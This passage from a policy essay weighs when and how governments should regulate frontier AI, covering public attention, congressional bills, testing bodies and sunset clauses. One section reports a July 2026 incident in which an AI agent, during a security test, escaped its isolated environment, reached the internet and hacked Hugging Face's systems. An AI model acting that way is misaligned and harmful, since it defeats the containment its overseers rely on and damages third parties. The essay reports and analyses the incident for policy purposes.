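| Loud, later, whether or not the technology is dangerous | 60% | 1.7 |
| Loud, later, only if the technology is dangerous | 60% | 6.5 |

The case for preferring quiet action depends heavily on whether the public becomes alarmed about the real risks. Leicht expects public feeling to be only weakly connected to them. Even someone who expects a strong connection has a reason to try quiet action first, since a failed attempt usually doesn't prevent action later, once the public is alarmed. The exception is a weak early law, which can prevent later action by letting politicians say they have dealt with AI.

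### Why a crisis may not help

Many advocates accept that their proposals cannot pass today but expect a frightening event to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay written before the summer of 2026, Leicht gives several reasons to doubt that it will. He compares these advocates to the French defence planners of the 1930s, who heeded the warning from Germany and built the Maginot Line, which the German army then went around.

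There may be no shock that draws public attention. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the public will see few small accidents, and the first serious harm may come from a well-resourced group that found a way past them. Near-misses rarely make national news. Job losses could build up slowly, as firms hire slightly fewer graduates each year, without any month bad enough to make headlines.

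A shock may also happen without anyone blaming AI. A cyberattack that relied on AI could look like the work of very capable human hackers, and legislators might respond by tightening security at power companies. Investigators might take years to establish where an engineered disease came from. The chance to legislate comes when the harm occurs, so an explanation two years later may change little. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to invest in tracing harms to AI quickly.

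The event might also be the wrong kind. A faked video that causes a stock market panic would draw attention to fake videos, and a wave of redundancies would bring in unions and employers, who have their own priorities. He adds that the first crisis probably matters most, because politicians take positions during it and are slow to change them.

Leicht offers these as possibilities, and they are reasons to doubt any particular forecast. They also slightly weaken his own case for haste, because if a crisis may never come, or may pass unnoticed, the quiet period could last longer than *Seductive Salience* implies.

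### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It did not name the source, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was an agent running on its models. During a security test, the agent had left its isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems.

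Experts disagreed with the headlines about what this meant. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said the agent had cheated while pursuing the goal the researchers set, and denied that it had "gone rogue". On that reading, containment still failed seriously, but the remedy is different from the one a machine rebellion would require.

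The incident went against several of Leicht's expectations. It was closer to a near-miss than a disaster, yet it made national news. Hugging Face immediately attributed the attack to AI, and the public learned which company was responsible about a week later. The incident also drew public attention to unpredictable behaviour by AI agents, which Leicht had listed in *Seductive Salience* among the risks with no easy route to such attention.

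His worry about attribution is still partly justified. OpenAI had reason to investigate and admit its role, while a criminal using a stolen model would have kept quiet. One case in which the developer came forward is weak evidence of how often observers will trace a harm to AI when nobody comes forward.

### What Congress did next

Two bills appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Such a switch helps only once someone has noticed the problem and knows which system to turn off.

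The other was the FRONTIER Act, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer, including independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports. The incident cannot have inspired most of this, because the sponsors had published a draft at the start of June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They had a proposal ready when a problem arrived, much as Kingdon described. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to fit the bill more closely to the problem by adding rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

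The alarm grew in September, when people in the industry gave dire warnings about frontier models. Senator Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and must not fail again with AI. But Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. According to Roll Call, several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September. Congress passed no law regulating AI before the midterms.

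After the Democrats' victory in November, the proposals became much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones as they stood on 4 December:

| Proposal | Main requirements | Who would test the models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised bill, without Obernolte formally on it |
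| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | Announced on 3 December, with no Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None had become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

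The incident seems to have helped advocates of frontier regulation. In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" when her office presented the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft's liability clause covers almost exactly this behavior. But the September warnings and the election also came between the July and December bills, so nobody can say how much of the change the incident caused.

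These three proposals do not fit well with the claim that public attention produces imprecise policy. Their sponsors wrote them when public attention was high, yet all three leave much of the technical work to evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, instead of setting a numerical limit in the statute.

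Its timetable is less reassuring, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, officials would have the broadest power without most of the narrower ones. Bargaining could also make any of the texts worse. Leicht expected a law passed in this period to come from haggling among politicians who felt they had to do something.

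His forecast has held up fairly well so far. At the start of 2026 he predicted deadlock until the midterms, partly because Democrats could expect better terms in the next Congress. The December bills offer them better terms on state laws. He expects the window to open after the new Congress begins work in January 2027, and to close when candidates start preparing for the presidential primaries late that year. He also thought the president would probably sign a bill with broad support, but Trump's comments in September make that less likely.

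### Is government supposed to react?

Dean Ball fears that early laws will lock in bad assumptions, and he accepts that legislators will often act after a problem appears. He thinks democratic government is meant to react. One advantage of reacting is that people who have lived with a problem can tell their representatives how it affects them, and they will notice if the law fails to help. A law against a danger that nobody has yet experienced has few voters to defend it when companies ask for exemptions.

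Making laws in reaction to harm works best when the first harm is visible and society can recover from it. The July incident met both conditions, but an engineered pandemic might meet neither, because its origin could stay unknown for years and a law passed afterward could not undo the deaths. Ball's principle is therefore a much stronger reason to wait on rules like those for how schools use chatbots than to wait on testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons, where he too would act earlier.

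### The legitimacy of early expert policy

A different objection is that experts have no right to settle such matters before the public has debated them. According to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, a policy can be legitimate because citizens took part in choosing it or because it solves their problems effectively. The argument for acting quietly relies almost entirely on the second kind of legitimacy, and nobody can check whether a policy works until some time after it takes effect.

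Leicht says the objection keeps him up at night. He answers that voters can judge the results around the next presidential election, which is more persuasive for technical decisions than for decisions about values. How to test whether a model can write malicious software is mostly a technical matter, and few citizens would feel cheated if specialists chose the method. But how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe depends on what people value, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority on that.

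In the AP-NORC poll, most adults put human control of AI among the government's most important aims, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. Specialists who quietly agreed to favour innovation would be overriding an existing public preference, but they would serve it by working out how to measure human control.

Passing a law in public does not fully answer the objection either. Even if Congress adopted the SAFE AI Act after months of televised debate, officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, not voters, could still decide how fast AI may improve. Legislators could reduce the problem by stating the law's aim in the statute and requiring the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions.

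### When political will is scarce

Some advocates of regulation disagree with the argument for keeping AI policy away from public attention. They say legislators already have plenty of proposals but lack a reason to vote for them while companies spend heavily to oppose them, and that only public attention can supply that reason.

Events in 2026 partly support the view that fairly technical measures do well when they get little public attention. In June the House Science Committee approved one such measure, Obernolte's bill to put the federal AI standards office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. But by mid-September, according to Saxena's count, no AI bill that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

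Public attention was not enough to pass a law either. By September, legislators had an incident, dozens of bills and a worried public, but the leaders who control the timetable still did not want a vote. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) records an appeal to those leaders, which produced no law. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place, but political conditions did not favor passage.

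Leicht argues that both sides should compromise before the public becomes angry, because companies that fear public anger will lead to a harsh law later have a reason to accept a moderate one now. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on a credible threat. If every advocate of regulation avoids stirring up the public, companies have less to fear, so those who do campaign publicly may be strengthening the position of those who negotiate in private.

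### Waiting to legislate and waiting to advocate

Advocates can keep working on a law while the government postpones it. They can draft clauses, persuade committee staff and look for a Republican co-sponsor without asking for a vote this year. This is the slow work in Kingdon's second stream, and someone who thinks Congress should wait until 2028 to regulate a particular risk still has good reason to begin it now. Leicht notes that before an issue becomes salient, spreading ideas takes only focused policy work and a little well-aimed political spending, not a big public campaign.

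Public campaigning carries a different risk, which is the loss of credibility. If an organisation warns of disaster within a year and is wrong, fewer people will listen the next time, and it cannot easily win them back. The best time to campaign for a law can therefore be later than the best time to pass it, and an organisation that thinks Congress should act today may still do well to save its most urgent warning until it has stronger evidence.

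Advocates who wait for a crisis to push for policy need to have a proposal ready when it comes. Obernolte and Trahan could introduce their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure because they had spent months on it. An advocate who started drafting only after the incident would have been choosing definitions in September, when the sponsors of existing bills were already asking for votes.

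## Building government capacity before deciding what to require

Governments can also do slow preparatory work before a decision is needed. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a strategy based on this, which they called "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to build regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, information, legal powers and procedures needed to regulate well. The proposal is "radical" because they think governments should be willing to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it.

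They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
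4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The essay does not defend its forecast about transformative AI, but calling it a "real possibility" is a modest claim. Even Dean Ball thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. More is known about the dangers than the essay suggests, and where specialists understand one well, as with AI-assisted hacking, uncertainty is a weaker reason to prepare instead of acting. The essay's prediction about oversight was supported two months after it appeared, when an administration that opposed AI regulation used export law to take two models offline.

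Winter and Bullock also assumed in preview drafts that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The April version doesn't depend on that assumption, so pessimists can accept its premises too. But pessimists have less reason to avoid heavy rules while the government builds capacity. Winter and Bullock answer that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so pessimists should support capacity-building while they campaign for something stronger.

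### How long capacity takes to build

Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, but they offer little evidence for this. The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, one of their models for AI security, supports their claim. The department published the first version in January 2020 and began writing the requirement into contracts in November 2025.

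Tests of AI models can also take a long time to develop. Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre announced a partnership in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that their first test came out in October 2026, 20 months later. Some of that time may have been spent waiting rather than working, since the centre changed its name and priorities over the same period. Britain moved faster, setting up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and publishing its testing institute's results on five models in May 2024. A government with money and political backing can therefore start testing in about a year, but binding standards seem to take much longer.

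Suppose the government in the base example learns that the technology is dangerous but then needs another period to build the agency that will enforce the rule. The technology does another 20 points of harm during that period, so the expected loss from waiting rises from 6 to 10, the same as from acting now. Building the agency in advance is therefore worth up to 4 points.

### What preparation costs companies

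The strategy also depends on preparation requiring almost no work from companies. Winter and Bullock say the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That counts only the work of sending the reports. Engineers and lawyers would also have had to collect and check the information. Even so, the companies did not object to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic asked only for changes to what they would report and how often, and for secure handling of the information.

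Other measures cost more. Winter and Bullock admit that outside audits are a heavier burden than reports, though still a fairly small one. Security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service is probably the most expensive item on their list, because a company would have to vet its staff and limit which researchers could use the weights. They want security standards to be voluntary but suggest that the government make them a condition of federal grants and contracts, which would leave a developer that sells to the Pentagon little choice. It is therefore fair to say that reporting duties and whistleblower protection cost "almost nothing", but doubtful that security does.

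### How capacity changes the value of waiting

Government capacity makes waiting more attractive. A government with staff who test models and read reports is more likely to get an answer in time. If it then regulates late, it can write a narrower rule because it has people who know how.

Suppose an unprepared government has a 40% chance of getting an answer while it waits, and its late rule would cost 20. Building capacity raises that chance to 80% and lowers the cost of the rule to 10. If no answer arrives, the government chooses either a late rule or no rule, whichever costs less.

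| Government that waits | Chance of an answer | Cost of a late rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 40% | 20 | 15.2 |
| With better information only | 80% | 20 | 10.4 |
| With a narrower rule only | 40% | 10 | 10.8 |
| With both | 80% | 10 | 7.6 |

Acting now carries a loss of 10 points, so an unprepared government should not wait, and neither improvement alone is quite enough to change that. With both, waiting is better as long as the capacity costs less than 2.4 points. If the legislature will not act this year anyway, the capacity is worth 7.6 points, because it halves the expected loss from waiting. These figures overstate the case for early action, because they assume that a government with no expertise can write a sound rule today.

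They also assume that decision-makers will listen to the experts. The United States already had a testing centre in June 2026, when officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in those decisions. Its expertise could do little to narrow the restrictions if the officials who controlled them weren't asking for it.

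### Measures that need an early start

Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, so that enough are available if something goes wrong. Companies can pay far more than governments, and Bullock (2026) mentions ten-figure offers from Meta. For the US, they suggest easier secondments from industry and a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. For the EU, they recommend faster hiring and less pressure to balance nationalities. A reserve corps would be cheap, but many of its members would work for the companies they were supposed to assess. Expertise in this field also goes out of date quickly, so experts need regular work on current models.

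Testing requires preparation because a good test has to be new. Models can learn the answers to a published test, so Scale keeps the questions in its chemistry test, DualChem, private. Experts wrote 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either good or harmful purposes, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The company then tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. That finding would help someone design a safeguard, but officials can't use it to determine what score should keep a model off the market.

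Security is the clearest case where delay removes an option, because a government can't recover model weights once a foreign state has copied them. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss how a better-funded agency could set security requirements through government purchasing. Officials have decades of experience protecting classified information, which few AI companies can match.

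Legislators can write whistleblower protection fairly quickly. SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves catastrophic risks, and EU law generally protects people only if they report a breach of the law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company has done nothing illegal. Governments need longer to build an office that can understand a technical disclosure and keep it secret, and employees may not use it until they have seen it protect someone.

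Sharing information among agencies also takes practice. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes how the White House hastily set up a task force after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to the model. Winter and Bullock want governments to set up secure channels, at home and among allies, before they need them. The American and British testing bodies have already evaluated some models together.

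### What the testing bodies can do

The US body began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Winter and Bullock put it at roughly one-tenth.

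| Body | Money and staff | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million a year | Test models under voluntary agreements and help write voluntary standards | Demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Test models that developers agree to share, and fund research | Compel companies, since the government set it up without statutory powers |
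| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Demand information, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and have the Commission impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Require developers to get its approval before each release |

Britain has paid for experts but has not given them legal powers. The EU has had legal powers since August 2026, but Winter and Bullock say it struggles to hire the experts it needs. The US centre has little money and no power to compel anyone. The Department of Commerce made it industry's main contact for testing, which works only if companies want to be tested.

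Officials in both the White House and Congress agree that the centre needs more money. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Roll Call quotes him as saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

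Money would not solve all of the centre's problems. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has run it since. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results on frontier models. In November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some of the centre's work is still public, including draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone, on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027.

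Much of the value of government capacity is that it improves the chance of getting an answer, but an answer that stays inside the White House helps only if the president wants to act on it.

### Giving officials powers they may misuse

Libertarians object that a regulator with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this concern is legitimate. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that hiring, testing and whistleblower protection are not powers that lend themselves to abuse. Bullock adds that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public later demands regulation.

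This is a good answer for testers who can only write reports. It is weaker for an agency that can also change legal definitions or bring conditional rules into force, and the essay recommends these powers too. In the base example, suppose that preparation halves the loss caused by a late rule, from 20 to 10, but also creates a 25% chance that the government restricts a harmless technology. The expected loss from waiting is then 8, the same as for an unprepared government that never makes this mistake. A strong enough temptation to regulate could therefore cancel the benefit of a narrower rule. But the officials who took Fable offline had no specialised powers over AI, so keeping a government weak does not guarantee that it will leave the technology alone.

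A related objection is that flexible powers weaken democratic control. An agency can update a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute, partly because it may skip the usual public comment period. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off but answer that an unprepared government might do something far less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret national project. That answer compares flexible agencies with the worst alternative, but a legislature could also write a narrow law itself, with advice from the agency's experts, and they give less reason to think this would be worse.

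The most serious danger is that a government might use its capacity to punish opponents or entrench itself in power. Winter and Bullock concede most of this. They discuss the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their main defence is that some kinds of capacity protect the public without making it easier for the government to threaten them. They think skill at testing models, for example, is unlikely to do much harm.

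That is probably right about testing itself, but if the White House can choose which findings to publish, it can release a damaging report on a company it dislikes and withhold one on a company it favours. The essay offers White House supervision as a safeguard, but that supervision could enable this favouritism. Independence is also getting harder to secure. A reader who commented on Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, which lets the president remove the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A legal duty to publish test results, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would be more practical than trying to insulate the agency from the president.

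### Private regulators

Some writers think private bodies could do most of this work. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed systems in which the government licenses private regulators that compete for AI companies' business. In Ball's version, companies that join would be protected from some lawsuits. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government and change their rules faster.

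Competition could also make private regulators lenient, because a company can choose the one with the weakest requirements. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could shop around for a better rating. A licensing office has to notice when a regulator becomes too lenient and revoke its licence, which requires people who understand AI. Winter and Bullock therefore reply that both proposals need a competent and well-funded government office. They add that a private group can't compel a company that refuses to join.

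The reply shows that private regulation needs some public capacity, but not that it needs as much as direct government regulation does. An office that checks the work of five private regulators could be smaller than one that tests every frontier model. Under private governance, the government may therefore need a different kind of agency, with more auditors and fewer people who write tests. Negligence law could also prevent some accidents, since a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. Bullock considers liability reform compatible with his strategy, though a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets.

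### When to use the capacity

Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once it is clear that an intolerable risk requires it. They do not say what evidence would make this clear or who should judge it. Another reader of Bullock's article thought that deciding when to use the option to regulate was the harder problem. A government that keeps preparing can always say that it will know more next year, and every new model gives it a reason to restart its assessment.

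One of the essay's own arguments also counts against its strategy. Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws partly because Congress passes so few laws (27 of its bills became law in 2023) and would be unlikely to replace the ban with anything. But a Congress that rarely passes laws may also fail to use the capacity it has funded. If building that capacity lowers the payoff by 1 point in the base example, waiting beats a rule that could pass today only if the chance of passing one later is above about 79%, up from 71%.

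Delegating powers to an agency in advance would reduce this problem but increase the danger of misuse. A less risky remedy is for people who favour waiting to state beforehand which findings would change their minds, as Ball did before OpenAI released o1. A testing centre could similarly publish in advance which results would lead it to recommend a binding rule. Politicians could still ignore the recommendation, but they would have to explain why.

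### Small measures and large dangers

The size of a danger doesn't determine the best first step. If AI may transform society within ten years and some of its risks are catastrophic, quarterly reports and a few hundred civil servants can seem inadequate. Yet inexpensive measures like these can be worth taking, whatever else a government does, if they improve a later decision. A severe restriction would do no good if it were aimed at the wrong target.

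The objection is stronger if much of the harm may occur during the preparation. Building capacity improves the later decision but prevents little harm in the meantime. In the base example, acting now is better if more than 40 of the 100 units of harm would occur during the wait, however good the preparation. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years should therefore want binding rules as well as a larger testing centre. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough once dire risks appear, but the first sign of such a risk might be an engineered pandemic.

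### Whether a 5% chance justifies almost any spending

Winter and Bullock defend nearly unlimited spending. They argue that even if the money for a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

This does not follow, because a positive impact can be small. A measure with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost. To justify the cost a thousand times over, success has to be worth 20,000 times the cost. Obernolte's amendment would have given the US centre $100 million a year, $90 million more than it gets now. At a 5% chance of success, the extra money breaks even if success is worth $1.8 billion, and it is easy to believe that a test that prevents one major cyberattack is worth that much. To justify the extra money a thousand times over,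 success would have to be worth $1.8 trillion. For a $100 billion programme, it would have to be worth more than ten years of world output.

The calculation also assumes that a measure that fails does no damage. If a measure has a 5% chance of doing good and a 4% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit falls by four-fifths. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures and count harm to innovation separately. But officials often can't tell in advance which measures will backfire, especially under the profound uncertainty that the essay assumes.

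A 5% chance also doesn't help a government choose between measures, because supporters of dozens of them could each claim one. A government that accepted every claim would still have to decide which measure to fund first. Only a limited number of people can test frontier models well, so a second billion dollars would buy much less than the first. Political capital, which the essay says governments should also spend almost without limit, is even scarcer. A senator who uses a year's influence to get the testing centre $100 million may have none left to help pass the law that would let the centre demand access to a model.

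## Rules that expire, adapt or wait for a trigger

A legislature that passes few laws has a strong reason to write ones it can correct easily. Four designs are meant to make this possible. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Scheduled review requires someone to reconsider a law by a certain date but leaves it in force in the meantime. An updatable definition lets an agency change a key term, such as the size of the models a law covers, without a new statute. A conditional, or if-then, rule is already law but takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

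The designs differ most in what happens if nobody does anything:

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | The legislature, by renewing it |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues unchanged | The legislature or an agency, after the review |
| Updatable definition | The old definition continues | The agency |
| Conditional rule | The rule stays dormant | Whoever decides that the trigger has occurred |

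### Sunset clauses

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing. Because passing anything is hard, this default helps opponents of a temporary law, who only have to block its renewal rather than win a vote to repeal it. The idea is at least as old as the US Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would force Congress to debate the army regularly in front of the voters.

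Gersen thinks temporary laws suit new risks especially well. Legislators who know little about a risk are likely to make mistakes, but by the time the law expires they may know more and be less frightened. Lobbyists who will need the same legislators again in three years also have a reason not to mislead them now.

In the base example, suppose the government adopts the 10-point rule for one period, learns the truth by the expiry date, and can recover 80% of the cost if the rule ends. If the technology is dangerous, legislators then have to vote to keep the rule, just as they would have to vote for a new one if they had waited. The table compares both choices with a permanent rule that has an even chance of repeal if the technology proves harmless:

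| Chance that legislators vote for the rule once they know of the danger | Wait, then vote | Act now with a sunset clause | Act now with a permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 13 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

In this example, the sunset clause is always better than waiting, because the rule prevents the first period's harm. But it is better than a permanent rule only if the chance of renewal is above about 78%. If the rule lapses while the technology is dangerous, the remaining 80 of harm occurs, as it would if the government had waited and then failed to act.

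The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an American law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks, shows how this can happen. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The law's future has remained uncertain through a year of alarm about AI-assisted hacking.

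Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes part of the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the policy that would return if the law expired. Few people in industry want to lose the cyber law's protections, which should make renewal easy but also gives Paul something to bargain with. A temporary AI safety rule might be harder to renew, because many of the companies it covers would be happy to see it expire.

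### Whether temporary laws end

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) examined temporary laws in Israel's parliament in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* and found that most of those he studied had expired, contrary to the common complaint that such laws never really end. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from about 3% of all laws in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. But expiry doesn't show that anyone learned from a law, and his findings cast doubt on the idea that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and regulate better.

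Gersen describes a mixed American record. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004 after lobbying in an election year. It renewed most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring powers in 2006 after an intense debate. One of those powers, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk, was due to expire again on 1 June 2015. That deadline helps explain why Congress ended the bulk collection so soon after the court ruled against it.

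A sunset clause can also make a bad law easier to pass. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports survey experiments in Israel on whether to let security services use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. People were more willing to approve a temporary policy when it was presented as a compromise, and more willing to extend a policy already in force than to approve a new one. The participants were members of the public, not legislators, and interrogation arouses stronger feelings than software audits do. Still, if renewing a rule is easier than enacting one, a sunset clause compares better with waiting than the table suggests, whether the rule is good or bad.

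Companies may wait for a temporary rule to end. Gersen warns that a rule requiring expensive changes can then look less effective than it would be if it were permanent, so legislators may drop it for the wrong reason. This problem would be worse for a three-year duty to rebuild a data centre's security than for a three-year duty to report accidents, which requires little investment. *After the sunset* argues that temporary legislation can affect behaviour even after it expires, so some good habits may continue.

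### Binding rules instead of warnings

Regulators who fear acting too early often issue informal warnings instead of rules. The legal scholar Tim Wu recommended these "agency threats" for new technologies that fit badly into existing law. Cortez (2014) disagrees in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*. His main example is the Food and Drug Administration, which took this approach to computerised medical devices in the late 1980s. Its warnings became outdated during a revolution in computing, and he argues that such inertia usually ends only after a tragedy or some other large failure.

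Cortez therefore wants agencies to use threats only briefly before taking binding action. He contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission, which began with informal principles for internet providers and soon made them binding. An agency worried about making a mistake can experiment with "timing rules", such as an expiry date.

Later events weakened the FCC example. A court struck down most of the agency's rules in 2014. The agency rewrote them in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck them down in 2025. So binding rules can be less stable than Cortez hoped, especially when the agency's legal powers are in doubt. The FDA example is still relevant to the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which could become outdated in the same way if no deadline forces officials to replace it.

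### Scheduled review

A review date avoids an accidental lapse but puts less pressure on legislators. Under California's SB 53, for example, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. Only the legislature can make the change, and if it ignores the report, the old definitions stay in force.

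A review works better when someone has to make a decision at the end of it. In 1992 Congress restricted exclusive deals between cable companies and the channels they owned, but the ban would end after ten years unless the FCC found it still necessary. This sunset clause meant the FCC could not simply file a report and leave the ban in place. The FCC extended the ban twice, then let it expire in 2012. Brookings' *Moving to Regulatory Standard Time for Rapidly Developing Technology* cites the decision as evidence that a second look is useful.

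Reviews can become routine even with an expiry date attached. In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive laws requiring periodic reviews of state agencies and closing those that legislators did not renew. About half the states adopted similar laws, and several later repealed or weakened them. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which associates these laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That is far too large to be a believable effect of reviewing agencies, and the estimate shrinks when the economists exclude poorly matched states. They argue more plausibly that the gains faded because the early reviews removed the weakest programmes and the surviving agencies learned how to pass.

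### Definitions an agency can update

The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law by letting the European Commission change some of its terms without new legislation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission can change that number as technology develops, but the European Parliament or the member states can block the change within a few months. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then continues automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object, whereas under a usual sunset clause it would end unless lawmakers renewed it.

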